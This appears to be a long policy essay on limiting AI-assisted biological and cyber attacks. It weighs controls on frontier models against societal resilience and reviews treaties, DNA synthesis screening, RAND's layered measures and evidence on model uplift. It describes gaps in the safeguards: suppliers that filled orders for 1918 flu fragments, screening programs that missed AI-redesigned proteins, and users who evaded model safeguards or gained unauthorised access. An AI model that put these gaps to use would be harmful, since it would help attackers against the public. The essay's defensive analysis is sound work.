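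**Defence** lowers the chance that the group cuts the power if it attacks anyway. The operator can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in its software, and can share warnings with other operators. Ali Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, suggests training a model on the grid's normal readings so it can flag a strange voltage before any equipment is damaged.

**Remedy** means dealing with the effects of a blackout once the power is out. Hospitals switch to backup power, engineers restart the grid using a plan they have rehearsed, and a compensation scheme spreads the cost.

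Bernardi and colleagues do not rank these measures or claim that they would be enough. They define resilience as society's capacity to keep adapting, which means identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. They warn that adaptation can be slow. Countries took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI may create new problems faster than institutions can respond to the old ones. So they treat adaptation as a complement to restrictions on models, and recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages to give society more time.

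Remedy is more promising for some weapons than for others. Most of the harm from an attack on a power grid stops once engineers restart the grid, but a contagious pathogen keeps spreading while officials are still identifying it.

### Whether defence can keep pace

Computer security offers the best evidence that defenders can benefit from a tool that attackers also have. Programs that automatically search software for weaknesses have for years worked at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Narayanan and Kapoor say defenders still gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. They also note that security was much worse on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be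 at real risk again.

Restricted access might spare defenders some of this by letting them use the best models first. Toner thinks defenders could, to some extent and in some cases, use a GPT-6-level model to stop attacks that use a GPT-5-level model. Anthropic has tried something similar with Mythos, a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Through a programme called Glasswing, the company gave Mythos to 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software before hackers had a comparable model. But at least one group has already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

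A head start in finding weaknesses helps only if someone then fixes them. Publishing a repair also reveals the weakness, which attackers can then exploit on any computer whose owner has not yet installed the update. The think tank IAPS warns in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that faster discovery could therefore increase the danger if repairs do not speed up too. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told company boards to act within months, not years. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the usual process of finding, disclosing and fixing weaknesses over weeks and months is fundamentally broken.

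The cost of running the best models could also favour attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) points out that a defender would have to use them on all its systems, which it may become unable to afford, while an attacker can spend the same computing power on one promising target. A county water company probably can't pay for this, though Apple probably can. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* therefore asks Congress to fund open-source developers, small businesses and local utilities.

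Defending against a pathogen looks much harder. Dario Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a pathogen spreads by itself, whereas detection, vaccination and treatment require large numbers of people to organise quickly. Unless the response is extremely fast, much of the damage happens before it begins. He supports work on early detection, rapid vaccines, protective equipment and ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, but he wants safeguards on models to be the main defence until such technology makes defence easier relative to attack. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models and would gain if governments restricted its open-weight competitors. However, his point about speed does not depend on his interests, and he is more hopeful about cyber defence, where his company also has products to sell.

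A better model would not remove the asymmetry Amodei describes. It might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of others. The best answer to Amodei is to have protective measures in place before an attack. Good masks for nurses and disinfected air in schools can protect people before anyone has identified the pathogen. But such measures are expensive and take years to install, so they will not be ready if the buffer is short and governments start late.

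Governments may well start preparing late. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American federal government is bad at all of this. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, which also puts most of the burden on the companies that created the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather repair the normal process of policymaking, but this is a serious weakness in their position, because telling a government to rely on resilience does not make anyone safer if it cannot protect its hospitals and water systems.

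Restricting access may weaken preparation. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published as the US government was turning to export controls on frontier models, warns that keeping these models from bad actors could divert money and political attention from upgrading vulnerable computer systems. Officials who believe they have contained a threat may also feel less pressure to prepare for it.

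### Permanent and temporary restriction

Much of this disagreement is about how long a restriction should last. Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models, and give defenders time to adapt. She agrees with most of this. She thinks some of them worry mainly about losing control of AI and talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. She objects to an indefinite regime against misuse, which is how she reads *Superintelligence Strategy*. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation as a policy but say that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

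In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, model controls cut an attack's average chance of success from 40 in 10,000 to 4.9 in 10,000, a reduction of about 35 in 10,000 for each year they are in place. Suppose society uses three years of restriction to prepare, after which every attack is a quarter as likely to succeed. The average is then 10 in 10,000 without model controls and about 1.2 with them, so a further year of restriction lowers it by only about 9.

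If Toner is right about falling costs, each further year of restriction is more difficult than the last, because more developers can build the dangerous model. If preparation works well, the restriction will eventually stop being worthwhile. If preparation fails or never happens, another year of restriction will remain as valuable as the first, and some people will want to make it permanent. Amodei's pessimism about defence suggests that biology may be closer to this second case. Pathogens would then be the threat for which governments most need a lasting restriction, but if Toner is right, that restriction would also become harder to maintain each year.

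Very fast progress would make both approaches harder. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would probably begin to improve itself within two to ten years and soon become far more capable than they allow for. The group was mainly concerned with hostile AI. It thinks ordinary security measures would eventually fail against such AI, but would be useful early on because they give society more time. Toner limits her argument to human attackers and is much less confident that society could adapt to machines more capable than people.

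A temporary restriction could end when society is prepared instead of on a set date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open-weight release by whether the danger it creates exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable a few years later. According to the framework, some societies can absorb more than others. But a developer that publishes weights cannot choose who receives them, and a rich country's vaccine factories may do little for people in a country that has none.

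## Controls on pathogens and materials, and the case for layers

People who want to control frontier models say that governments cannot police pathogens and their ingredients well enough. Narayanan and Kapoor say that most of the policing should focus on those pathogens and ingredients. Governments have been trying to police them for decades through a treaty, national rules on dangerous pathogens, export controls, ordinary police work and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, so there is a record for judging both claims.

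### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. Nearly every state has joined. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspection body, and a member that suspects another of cheating can do little more than complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

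Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. The first objection is hard to answer. A nuclear inspector can measure how much uranium a plant holds and ask about any that is missing. Pathogens grow, so there is no fixed stock to account for, and a plant that could make a weapon may look just like one that makes vaccines.

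The treaty binds states, so it reaches terrorist groups only through the criminal laws its members have to pass, which some members enforce much better than others. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes the Convention as poorly suited to AI because it is older than the technology. But its main weakness existed long before AI, and even if inspectors visited state facilities, they would probably never find a small group in a rented laboratory.

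### Rules on listed pathogens

National rules apply more directly to small groups. In the United States, a laboratory that keeps any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins must register with the government and secure its stocks, and the FBI checks everyone who has access to them. A little over 200 laboratories are registered. Congress began building this system after a white supremacist in Ohio bought plague bacteria by post in 1995, and tightened it after someone mailed letters containing anthrax in 2001. Britain has similar rules.

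These rules make it hard for an outsider to buy or steal a listed pathogen, but they do much less to stop insiders. The anthrax letters killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist whose job gave him access to the bacteria. Ivins died before the evidence could be tested in court. The rules also cover only listed pathogens, so a new one is not covered until an official adds it, and they cannot stop anyone from finding a listed one in nature.

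A separate set of rules covers experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. According to CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk*, US oversight of these experiments applies mainly to federally funded research, so the government has little view of the rest. The rules for federally funded research are also unsettled. Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) explains that a May 2025 presidential order replaced the 2024 policy on such research and told the White House science office to write a stricter one. The office had not published it by August 2026.

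The Hoover Institution's *Biosecurity Really* goes further and calls for a default ban on research with pathogens that could cause a pandemic, along with biological audits of private companies. The ban would at least apply regardless of who funded the work, but it would also stop some of the vaccine research that defence against these pathogens depends on.

### Equipment and police work

About 40 governments coordinate their export rules through the Australia Group, an informal body founded in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with imported supplies. Its members agree on lists of pathogens, chemicals and equipment that companies need a licence to export. The United States has added its own controls on certain DNA synthesis tools and software, and the Belfer Center notes that the Trump administration kept them.

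Export licensing can slow a state that is trying to build a weapons programme with foreign machines, but it does little about domestic sales or used equipment that has already been resold. A small group may not need any of the controlled items. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, a 2026 journal article on AI and biology, recommends better enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment, which suggests that some current rules are weaker in practice than on paper.

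Police and intelligence agencies can act on intent, whatever the weapon. In June 2018, German police arrested a man in Cologne who had made the poison ricin, after a foreign intelligence service reportedly noticed his online purchases. But police have very little to notice when one person buys ordinary supplies and tells nobody, whereas members of a large group may talk. The Hoover Institution wants a permanent intelligence programme devoted to biology, to look for faint signs as well as obvious ones.

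### Screening orders for DNA

Synthesis screening is the material control that matters most to the argument about AI. To use a design produced by a model, someone has to turn it into physical DNA or RNA, which most laboratories buy from specialised suppliers. Suppliers that screen compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a real researcher with a reason to want it.

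AI does not remove this step. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a virologist says nobody can manufacture a virus without supplies from the biology industry, though he or she thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways. The Belfer Center agrees that physical bottlenecks still matter but finds that they are weakening.

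The ingredients can still be obtained, however. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes into a government building beside the White House. They held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly. Casagrande was there to warn officials about a chatbot that, he said, had given him the recipe. His demonstration was as much a warning about the market in materials, since the chatbot had not supplied the ingredients. But an expert's ability to collect them doesn't prove that a novice could collect or use them.

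Two studies have tested screening more systematically. In the first, published in 2024, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus's genome from 38 companies, with the FBI's approval. Thirty-six of the companies, or 95%, sent them. The fragments cannot infect anyone, and turning them into a working virus takes considerable skill. The buyers were also biosecurity researchers, so a company that looked them up might reasonably have trusted them. Still, screening does not remove much risk if it lets through 95% of the orders it is meant to question.

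The second study, which a team led by Microsoft scientists published in *Science* in October 2025, tested the screening software. The team reported using freely available AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins. It then ran the corresponding sequences through four screening programs, without making any of the proteins. The programs did well with the original proteins but could not reliably catch the redesigned ones. The team and the software makers wrote a patch before they published the result, as ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) also mentions. The patched programs caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function.

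That last figure depends on a prediction about which versions would work, because no one tested them in a laboratory. The repair helps with variations on known proteins, but a screening program that works by resemblance has nothing to compare a design with if its harmful function has never existed before. The Washington Times (2025) reported that one critic, Endy, was not convinced the repair would be enough. He and his colleagues had asked whether it would be easier for AI to design such a function or to detect one, and nobody has answered this yet.

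The two results are compatible because the *Science* study measured what good software can recognise, while the purchase test measured what companies do. Better software makes no difference at a supplier that doesn't install it or that ships flagged orders anyway. In the short run, getting every supplier to use the existing programs would probably improve safety more than raising their detection rate from 97% to 99%.

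It has to be nearly every supplier, because customers can shop around. Suppose, with invented figures, that each supplier stops 80% of dangerous orders and that their mistakes are independent. An attacker who approaches five of them has a chance of

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

that at least one fills the order. But the chance that at least one of the five notices something wrong is

1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%.

An attacker who is refused can improve their odds by trying other suppliers, but if suppliers have to report refusals to someone who can investigate, each attempt also risks getting the attacker caught.

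### The law on screening

American rules briefly moved in this direction. A framework issued in 2024 required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened every order, verified customers who wanted dangerous sequences and reported suspicious requests. The Belfer Center points out that it applied only to organisations that received federal money, because the president needed Congress to impose it on anyone else. The order of May 2025 superseded this framework too and called for a revised version. In July 2025 the government's AI Action Plan recommended a similar requirement, backed by enforcement rather than suppliers' own assurances. The Belfer Center found in August 2026 that officials had not yet turned the plan's priorities into policy.

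Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* in January 2026, and the Senate referred it to a committee. The bill would require every gene synthesis supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, regardless of who funds the research, and would have auditors test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The Belfer Center still listed the bill as proposed legislation in August.

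The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. It cannot bind suppliers until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024, asking suppliers to check both orders and customers.

A legal duty would not be very burdensome for much of the industry. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which supports the Senate bill, says that many leading American companies already meet the bill's standards. These companies pay for the checks, while competitors that skip them can sell a little more cheaply and quickly. A law would remove that advantage within its territory, but it would not reach a foreign supplier with only foreign customers. It would also have to cover benchtop synthesisers, because these machines let a laboratory make its own DNA. The 2024 framework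 included their manufacturers for the same reason.

### RAND's nine measures

RAND (2026) takes a third position between restricting models and relying on society's defences. In *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, published in August 2026, Steph Guerra and her colleagues argue that no single safeguard can prevent an AI-assisted biological attack. They followed the path from the first idea to a finished weapon, asked where different kinds of attacker would get stuck, and chose nine measures that cover for one another's weaknesses:

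- Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open models and managed access, the vetting of users described earlier.
- One expands the screening of products and customers to more of the biological ingredients that an attacker would need.
- Two are meant to detect misuse. AI companies would monitor the use of their models in real time, and companies, agencies and governments would share warning signs.
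- Three are meant to deter attackers, through early warning of outbreaks, better ways of tracing an attack to whoever made it, and a rapid medical response.

Only the first three restrict what a user can get from an AI tool. Monitoring doesn't directly restrict anyone, but it works only on a hosted model, so four of the nine depend on some control over AI. The other five would still be useful if every model were public, and much of what they cover resembles Toner's list of preparations. Guerra's team differs from her mainly in treating limits on access as a lasting part of the defence.

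The team sorted attackers into six types, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose science nearly matches America's. ScholarPeer describes a trade-off among them. Someone working alone with little training may be unable to continue without a particular answer or ingredient. A state has its own virologists and can make its own DNA, so refusing it answers or ingredients achieves little. But a state's government wants to survive, so it has less reason to attack if it expects investigators to trace the attack or other countries to contain the outbreak within weeks. The strategy therefore includes public health as a form of deterrence, a point Axios also highlighted.

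A group that is both rich and fanatical is a difficult case. RAND expects that well-funded groups, like states, may respond to higher costs or a greater risk of being caught. ScholarPeer, however, gives ideologically driven groups as an example of attackers who are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. Aum Shinrikyo was both rich and ideologically driven, and its history supports both descriptions. It feared the police enough to destroy its best sarin, then attacked the subway anyway. Neither refusing access nor threatening punishment looks reliable against a similar group with good technical help. Measures that detect the plot before it is finished are the most likely to work.

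Detection is also the least familiar part of the strategy. An attacker might question several models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy equipment from different shops, so each company would see only one slightly odd customer. According to the report's summary, reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, these signs form a recognisable pattern only when someone looks at them together, and no single company or agency can build the system needed to do that. War on the Rocks mentions a recent disclosure in which Anthropic described five cases of users hiding their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic could see the questions, but a DNA supplier would be better placed to see whether the same people were buying anything.

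Some invented numbers show what pooling would gain and what it would cost. Suppose that a million legitimate researchers and one attacker use these services, and that any given warning sign appears for 1% of the researchers and has a 50% chance of appearing for the attacker. If the signs are independent, then

| Signs required before anyone investigates | Researchers flagged | Chance of flagging the attacker |
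|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 50% |
| Two | 100 | 25% |
| Three | 1 | 12.5% |

Pooling makes investigation possible, because police could look into 100 scientists but not 10,000. At this threshold, though, the attacker still escapes three times in four. Pooling also means that companies would pass information about mostly innocent customers to a central body. The report's summary calls for investment and "legal clarification", and the latter would involve a good deal of politics.

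The strategy covers only attacks at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Guerra's team focused on preventing a release rather than responding to one. In a RAND (2026) podcast, Guerra puts confirmed deaths from COVID-19 at about 7 million, which would set the threshold near 70 million. She compares this with the 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. An engineered outbreak that killed a million people would be a historic catastrophe but would fall below this threshold. Most of the nine measures should also help against smaller attacks, though basic screening would probably matter more and deterring states less.

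Timing is a bigger difficulty. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest measures would take more than four years to build, so they would be ready in late 2030 at the earliest if work had begun when the report came out. Toner's adaptation buffer may last only a couple of years. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that governments should build the layers before the danger becomes undeniable, and that they still have time. But if the slower layers arrive after the dangerous models do, the quicker ones will be the only protection in the meantime. Delaying the spread of those models would shorten this gap.

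The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January that the experts it consulted also converged on layers that span AI and biology. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends the same, arguing that American measures are ill-equipped for the threat. This agreement gives the approach some support, but it is easy to agree on layers in general. Limited budgets require a choice among them, and that choice depends on how the layers interact.

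### When layers multiply

Suppose an attacker has to get past two checks, a model's safeguards and a DNA supplier's screening, and that each misses 20% of attempts. The share that gets past both is

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses.

If two checks each miss 20% of attempts and fail independently, 4% of attempts get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If every attempt that gets past the first also gets past the second, the figure is 20%, and the second check adds nothing. If half of them do, the figure is 10%.

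With nine independent checks of this quality, only about one attempt in two million would succeed. Nobody should believe a number like that, because attackers differ. Imagine 100 attempts, of which 10 come from well-funded groups that can get past any access control and 90 come from lone actors who get past each one a ninth of the time. Every check still misses 20% on average, since 10 + 90 ÷ 9 = 20. But two checks together miss

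10 + 90 ÷ 81 ≈ 11 attempts,

nearly three times as many as the simple multiplication suggests. A third check of the same kind brings this down only to about 10, because almost everyone left is from a well-funded group. If better detection and tracing instead persuaded half of those groups not to try, the total would fall from 11 to about 6. This is the arithmetic behind RAND's insistence on different measures for different attackers. Once access controls have stopped most of the people they can stop, the next investment should go to something else.

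AI itself could make the checks fail together. In the podcast, Guerra says AI might add to the danger in three ways: by helping people acquire biological weapons, by helping them get around the controls on materials, and by designing weapons not found in nature. Someone who obtains an unrestricted model has already got past the limits on AI access, and the model may then help them get past the controls on materials. The *Science* study found a version of this problem, in which freely available design tools produced sequences that the screening programs missed. Repairing the programs made the checks more independent again, at least for a time.

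A screening system's failure rate depends partly on which models attackers can use, so a government that relies on material controls has another reason to delay some releases. Developers also have a reason to want material controls, because if their own safeguards fail, they will want DNA suppliers whose checks don't depend on customers having told a chatbot the truth.

### How material controls score

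The table applies the four tests of practicality to the main material controls. Police work is left out because it depends more on the suspect than on the material.

| Control | Actors it must bind | Risk it removes | How long it lasts | Burden on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on listed pathogens | A few hundred laboratories in the United States, and their equivalents abroad | Good against outsiders, poor against insiders and unlisted pathogens | Decades, if officials update the lists | Heavy for the laboratories concerned, none for most others |
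| Export controls on equipment | Manufacturers in every major exporting country | Modest against states, little against a small local group | Declines as more countries make the equipment | Moderate, mostly delay |
| Synthesis screening | Dozens of suppliers, plus makers of benchtop machines | Low in the 2024 purchase test, potentially high if all suppliers comply | Long, but needs regular repair | Light for most orders |

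Synthesis screening does best overall, and its weakest score comes from a choice that governments could reverse. The purchase test involved 38 suppliers, which is more than the number of companies with frontier models but few enough for a regulator to audit. As with model controls, a single supplier outside the system can serve customers who were refused elsewhere. Still, a careless supplier does less damage than a developer that publishes a dangerous model, because the supplier fills one order at a time and a regulator can shut it down.

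The same difference affects how long the controls last. When the Microsoft team found a flaw in screening, the software makers could repair it for every later order, although nobody could recover DNA that had already shipped. This partly supports the assumption in the earlier ten-year comparison that material controls hold steady while model controls expire. But material controls hold steady only if someone keeps testing and repairing them, and benchtop machines could eventually let many laboratories bypass suppliers.

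The evidence on how much risk these controls remove is less favourable. The comparison assumed that a government could halve each group's chance of acquiring materials. If 36 of 38 suppliers will fill a dangerous order, screening falls far short of that, and some attackers could avoid suppliers altogether. A country that required screening, audited it and made suppliers report refusals might well cut the chance by more than half. As of August 2026 the United States had not done this, so controls on models would compete with a system that its own supporters consider unfinished.

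The clearest advantage of material controls is that they impose a lighter burden. A DNA supplier has to question only the small share of customers whose orders resemble something dangerous, whereas an AI company has to distinguish researchers from attackers when both may ask nearly identical questions.

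## How much a model adds to an attacker's ability

Keeping a model from attackers lowers the risk only by as much as the model would have helped them. Specialists call this help "uplift", meaning the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they use a model, compared with the tools they had before. In the earlier examples, a capable model raised the invented group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 40 in 10,000. Much of the case for controlling models depends on whether real uplift is anywhere near that large.

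### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

Very few groups have tried to cause mass deaths with a pathogen or toxin, so people on both sides of the argument often cite Aum Shinrikyo. Philipp Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, counts the cult's programme as one of only two known attempts by a non-state group to make biological weapons and release them into the air. The other was the anthrax letters of 2001.

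Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, owned some two dozen properties and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had trained in veterinary medicine and then done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. In 1990 the cult tried to make botulinum toxin, a poison that certain bacteria produce. It made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid and sprayed large volumes near two American naval bases, an airport, the Japanese parliament and other places, but nobody fell ill. The cult had already tried the liquid on mice, which stayed healthy, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no sign of illness. In 1993 the cult released 10 to 20 tonnes of anthrax slurry, again hurting nobody, most likely because it had only a harmless strain used in vaccines.

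Choussat attributes these failures to missing knowledge, but interviews with cult members suggest another explanation for the anthrax failure. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) draws on long conversations with leading members, some on death row. Two of them said the cult knew it had a vaccine strain and planned to make it more lethal through genetic engineering. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the *Aum Shinrikyo* study, thinks this was almost certainly beyond the cult's ability. If the two members were telling the truth, the cult understood its problem with anthrax but lacked the skill to solve it.

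Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said when he presented the findings on the Aum Shinrikyo cult that someone with the right training can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Specialists call this tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a thing or by working beside someone who can do it. The head of Aum's biological weapons programme had studied viruses and had little tacit knowledge of bacteria.

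Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, puts more weight on organisation. She argues that a weapons programme depends on how its managers arrange the work and on whether its scientists can learn from one another. These factors constrained Aum and South Africa's small state programme just as they constrained much larger ones. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because people hiding their work cannot easily share what they have learned. Aum's priorities, for example, followed its leader's whims, and in 1990 it dismantled its weapons facilities because members took arrests over a land deal as a sign of an imminent police raid.

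The three explanations imply different amounts of uplift. A chatbot could have supplied missing facts. It could have helped less with missing skill, although it might have helped members work out why a batch had failed. It could have done very little about poor management, since leaders who sprayed a liquid even though it had not harmed a mouse might also have ignored a chatbot's advice. Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes the barrier at all. As George Mason University (2024) summarises her view, new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create.

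Her point about secrecy is also a reason to worry about models. A secret group can't safely ask an outside expert for help, because the expert might become suspicious and call the police. The group can avoid that risk by using a model running on its own computer. That would ease one of the constraints she describes, even if the group remained badly run.

Bleek thinks several obstacles would each have been enough to stop Aum. Even with a dangerous strain, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it, and if it had succeeded, it would probably have infected its own members and few other people. A model would therefore have had to help at several stages. But Bleek warns that much of the failure came from bungling, which a later group might avoid, and that repeated failure did not discourage the cult. A model that helps diagnose mistakes is more useful to a group that keeps trying for years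 than to one that gives up after the first attempt.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct evidence on how much models help with hands-on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They offered the participants 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, and the companies' safety filters were off.

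The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus that is not known to cause disease, and measure RNA. Both groups took safety training and a four-hour course on using LLMs, but had no other training. They received goals without instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

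The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance, and Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any single task either.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Pooling the results from all the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that the model reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. The same analysis gives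 about an 86% probability that the model helped at all.

A gain of this size could compound over a project. If a project required success on three tasks, and each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance would rise by a factor of 1.42³, or almost three. The trial did not show this effect. For the three central tasks together, the pooled estimate was a factor of 1.32, with a similarly wide interval.

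Chat records suggest that the models did not help more because, although they gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, they often proposed the wrong sequences or materials for assembling DNA. As a result, people with AI asked for materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. During the trial, people using AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

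The popularity of videos supports Danzig's view that this work depends on practical skill. But more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be difficult without a mentor, so some of that skill seems easier to pick up than the tacit-knowledge argument implies. The trial also casts doubt on the view that a lack of expertise is all that keeps small groups from succeeding, because five novices completed the central tasks in eight weeks with only the internet. However, they had a good laboratory and did not have to hide.

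The trial can rule out a dramatic effect from those models on people like the participants. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that about 40% of the AI group, or 31 people, would complete the central tasks, but only four did. The trial cannot rule out a moderate effect, because so few people in either group finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect.

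The result is also hard to apply to an actual attacker. Participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. If most novices would fail at those steps whatever advice they got, the trial overstates how useful AI would be. On the other hand, participants worked alone, could not study outside their sessions and often used the models in basic ways. Two in five of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. An organised group with months to practise might gain more from the models. Hong and colleagues therefore advise against treating their figures as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

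The obvious next step is to repeat the trial with newer models. The developer Reflection has started laboratory trials but has published only a small planning exercise, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Novices used either Reflection's own model, Beam, or a competitor, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. One participant's result was far from the rest, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial was too small to support that conclusion, because it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Reflection was also assessing a model that it wanted to release.

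### Knowledge tests and developers' thresholds

Models look much more dangerous in tests of knowledge than in laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test asks specialised questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model in the original study answered 43.8% correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own areas. The review also cites a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, in which novices with an LLM were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The corresponding figure for a typical laboratory task in the trial by Hong and colleagues was 1.42.

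Part of the gap comes from the physical work, and part from the way the tests are written. A test gives the model a precise question in an expert's vocabulary, whereas a novice whose experiment has failed has to work out what to ask and may not notice that the answer is wrong. The review suggests that, for this reason, people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting a difference.

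The high test scores may therefore matter most for a group that already includes a trained biologist, as Aum did. Such a group needs less help but can make better use of it.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons make a similar distinction. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2. The company said the second judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Opus 5 in July and, with some uncertainty, about Mythos 5.1 in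 September. It limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

CB-1 is compatible with the laboratory trial, despite an apparent conflict. The 2026 models are about a year newer than most of those in the trial, and a person with a basic technical background has somewhat more skill than a novice. The threshold is also a rule for deciding which safeguards a model needs, so a cautious company can apply it before anyone has shown that the model would enable a real person to complete the laboratory work. Anthropic's judgment is therefore good evidence of what its staff worry about but weaker evidence of how many more attacks would succeed.

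Anthropic also has reasons to overstate the danger, which advertises how capable the model is, and to understate it, which makes the model easier to sell. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside organisations, run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated CB-2 test dated from May 2026, so Anthropic was judging its September model partly with tests introduced for an earlier one.

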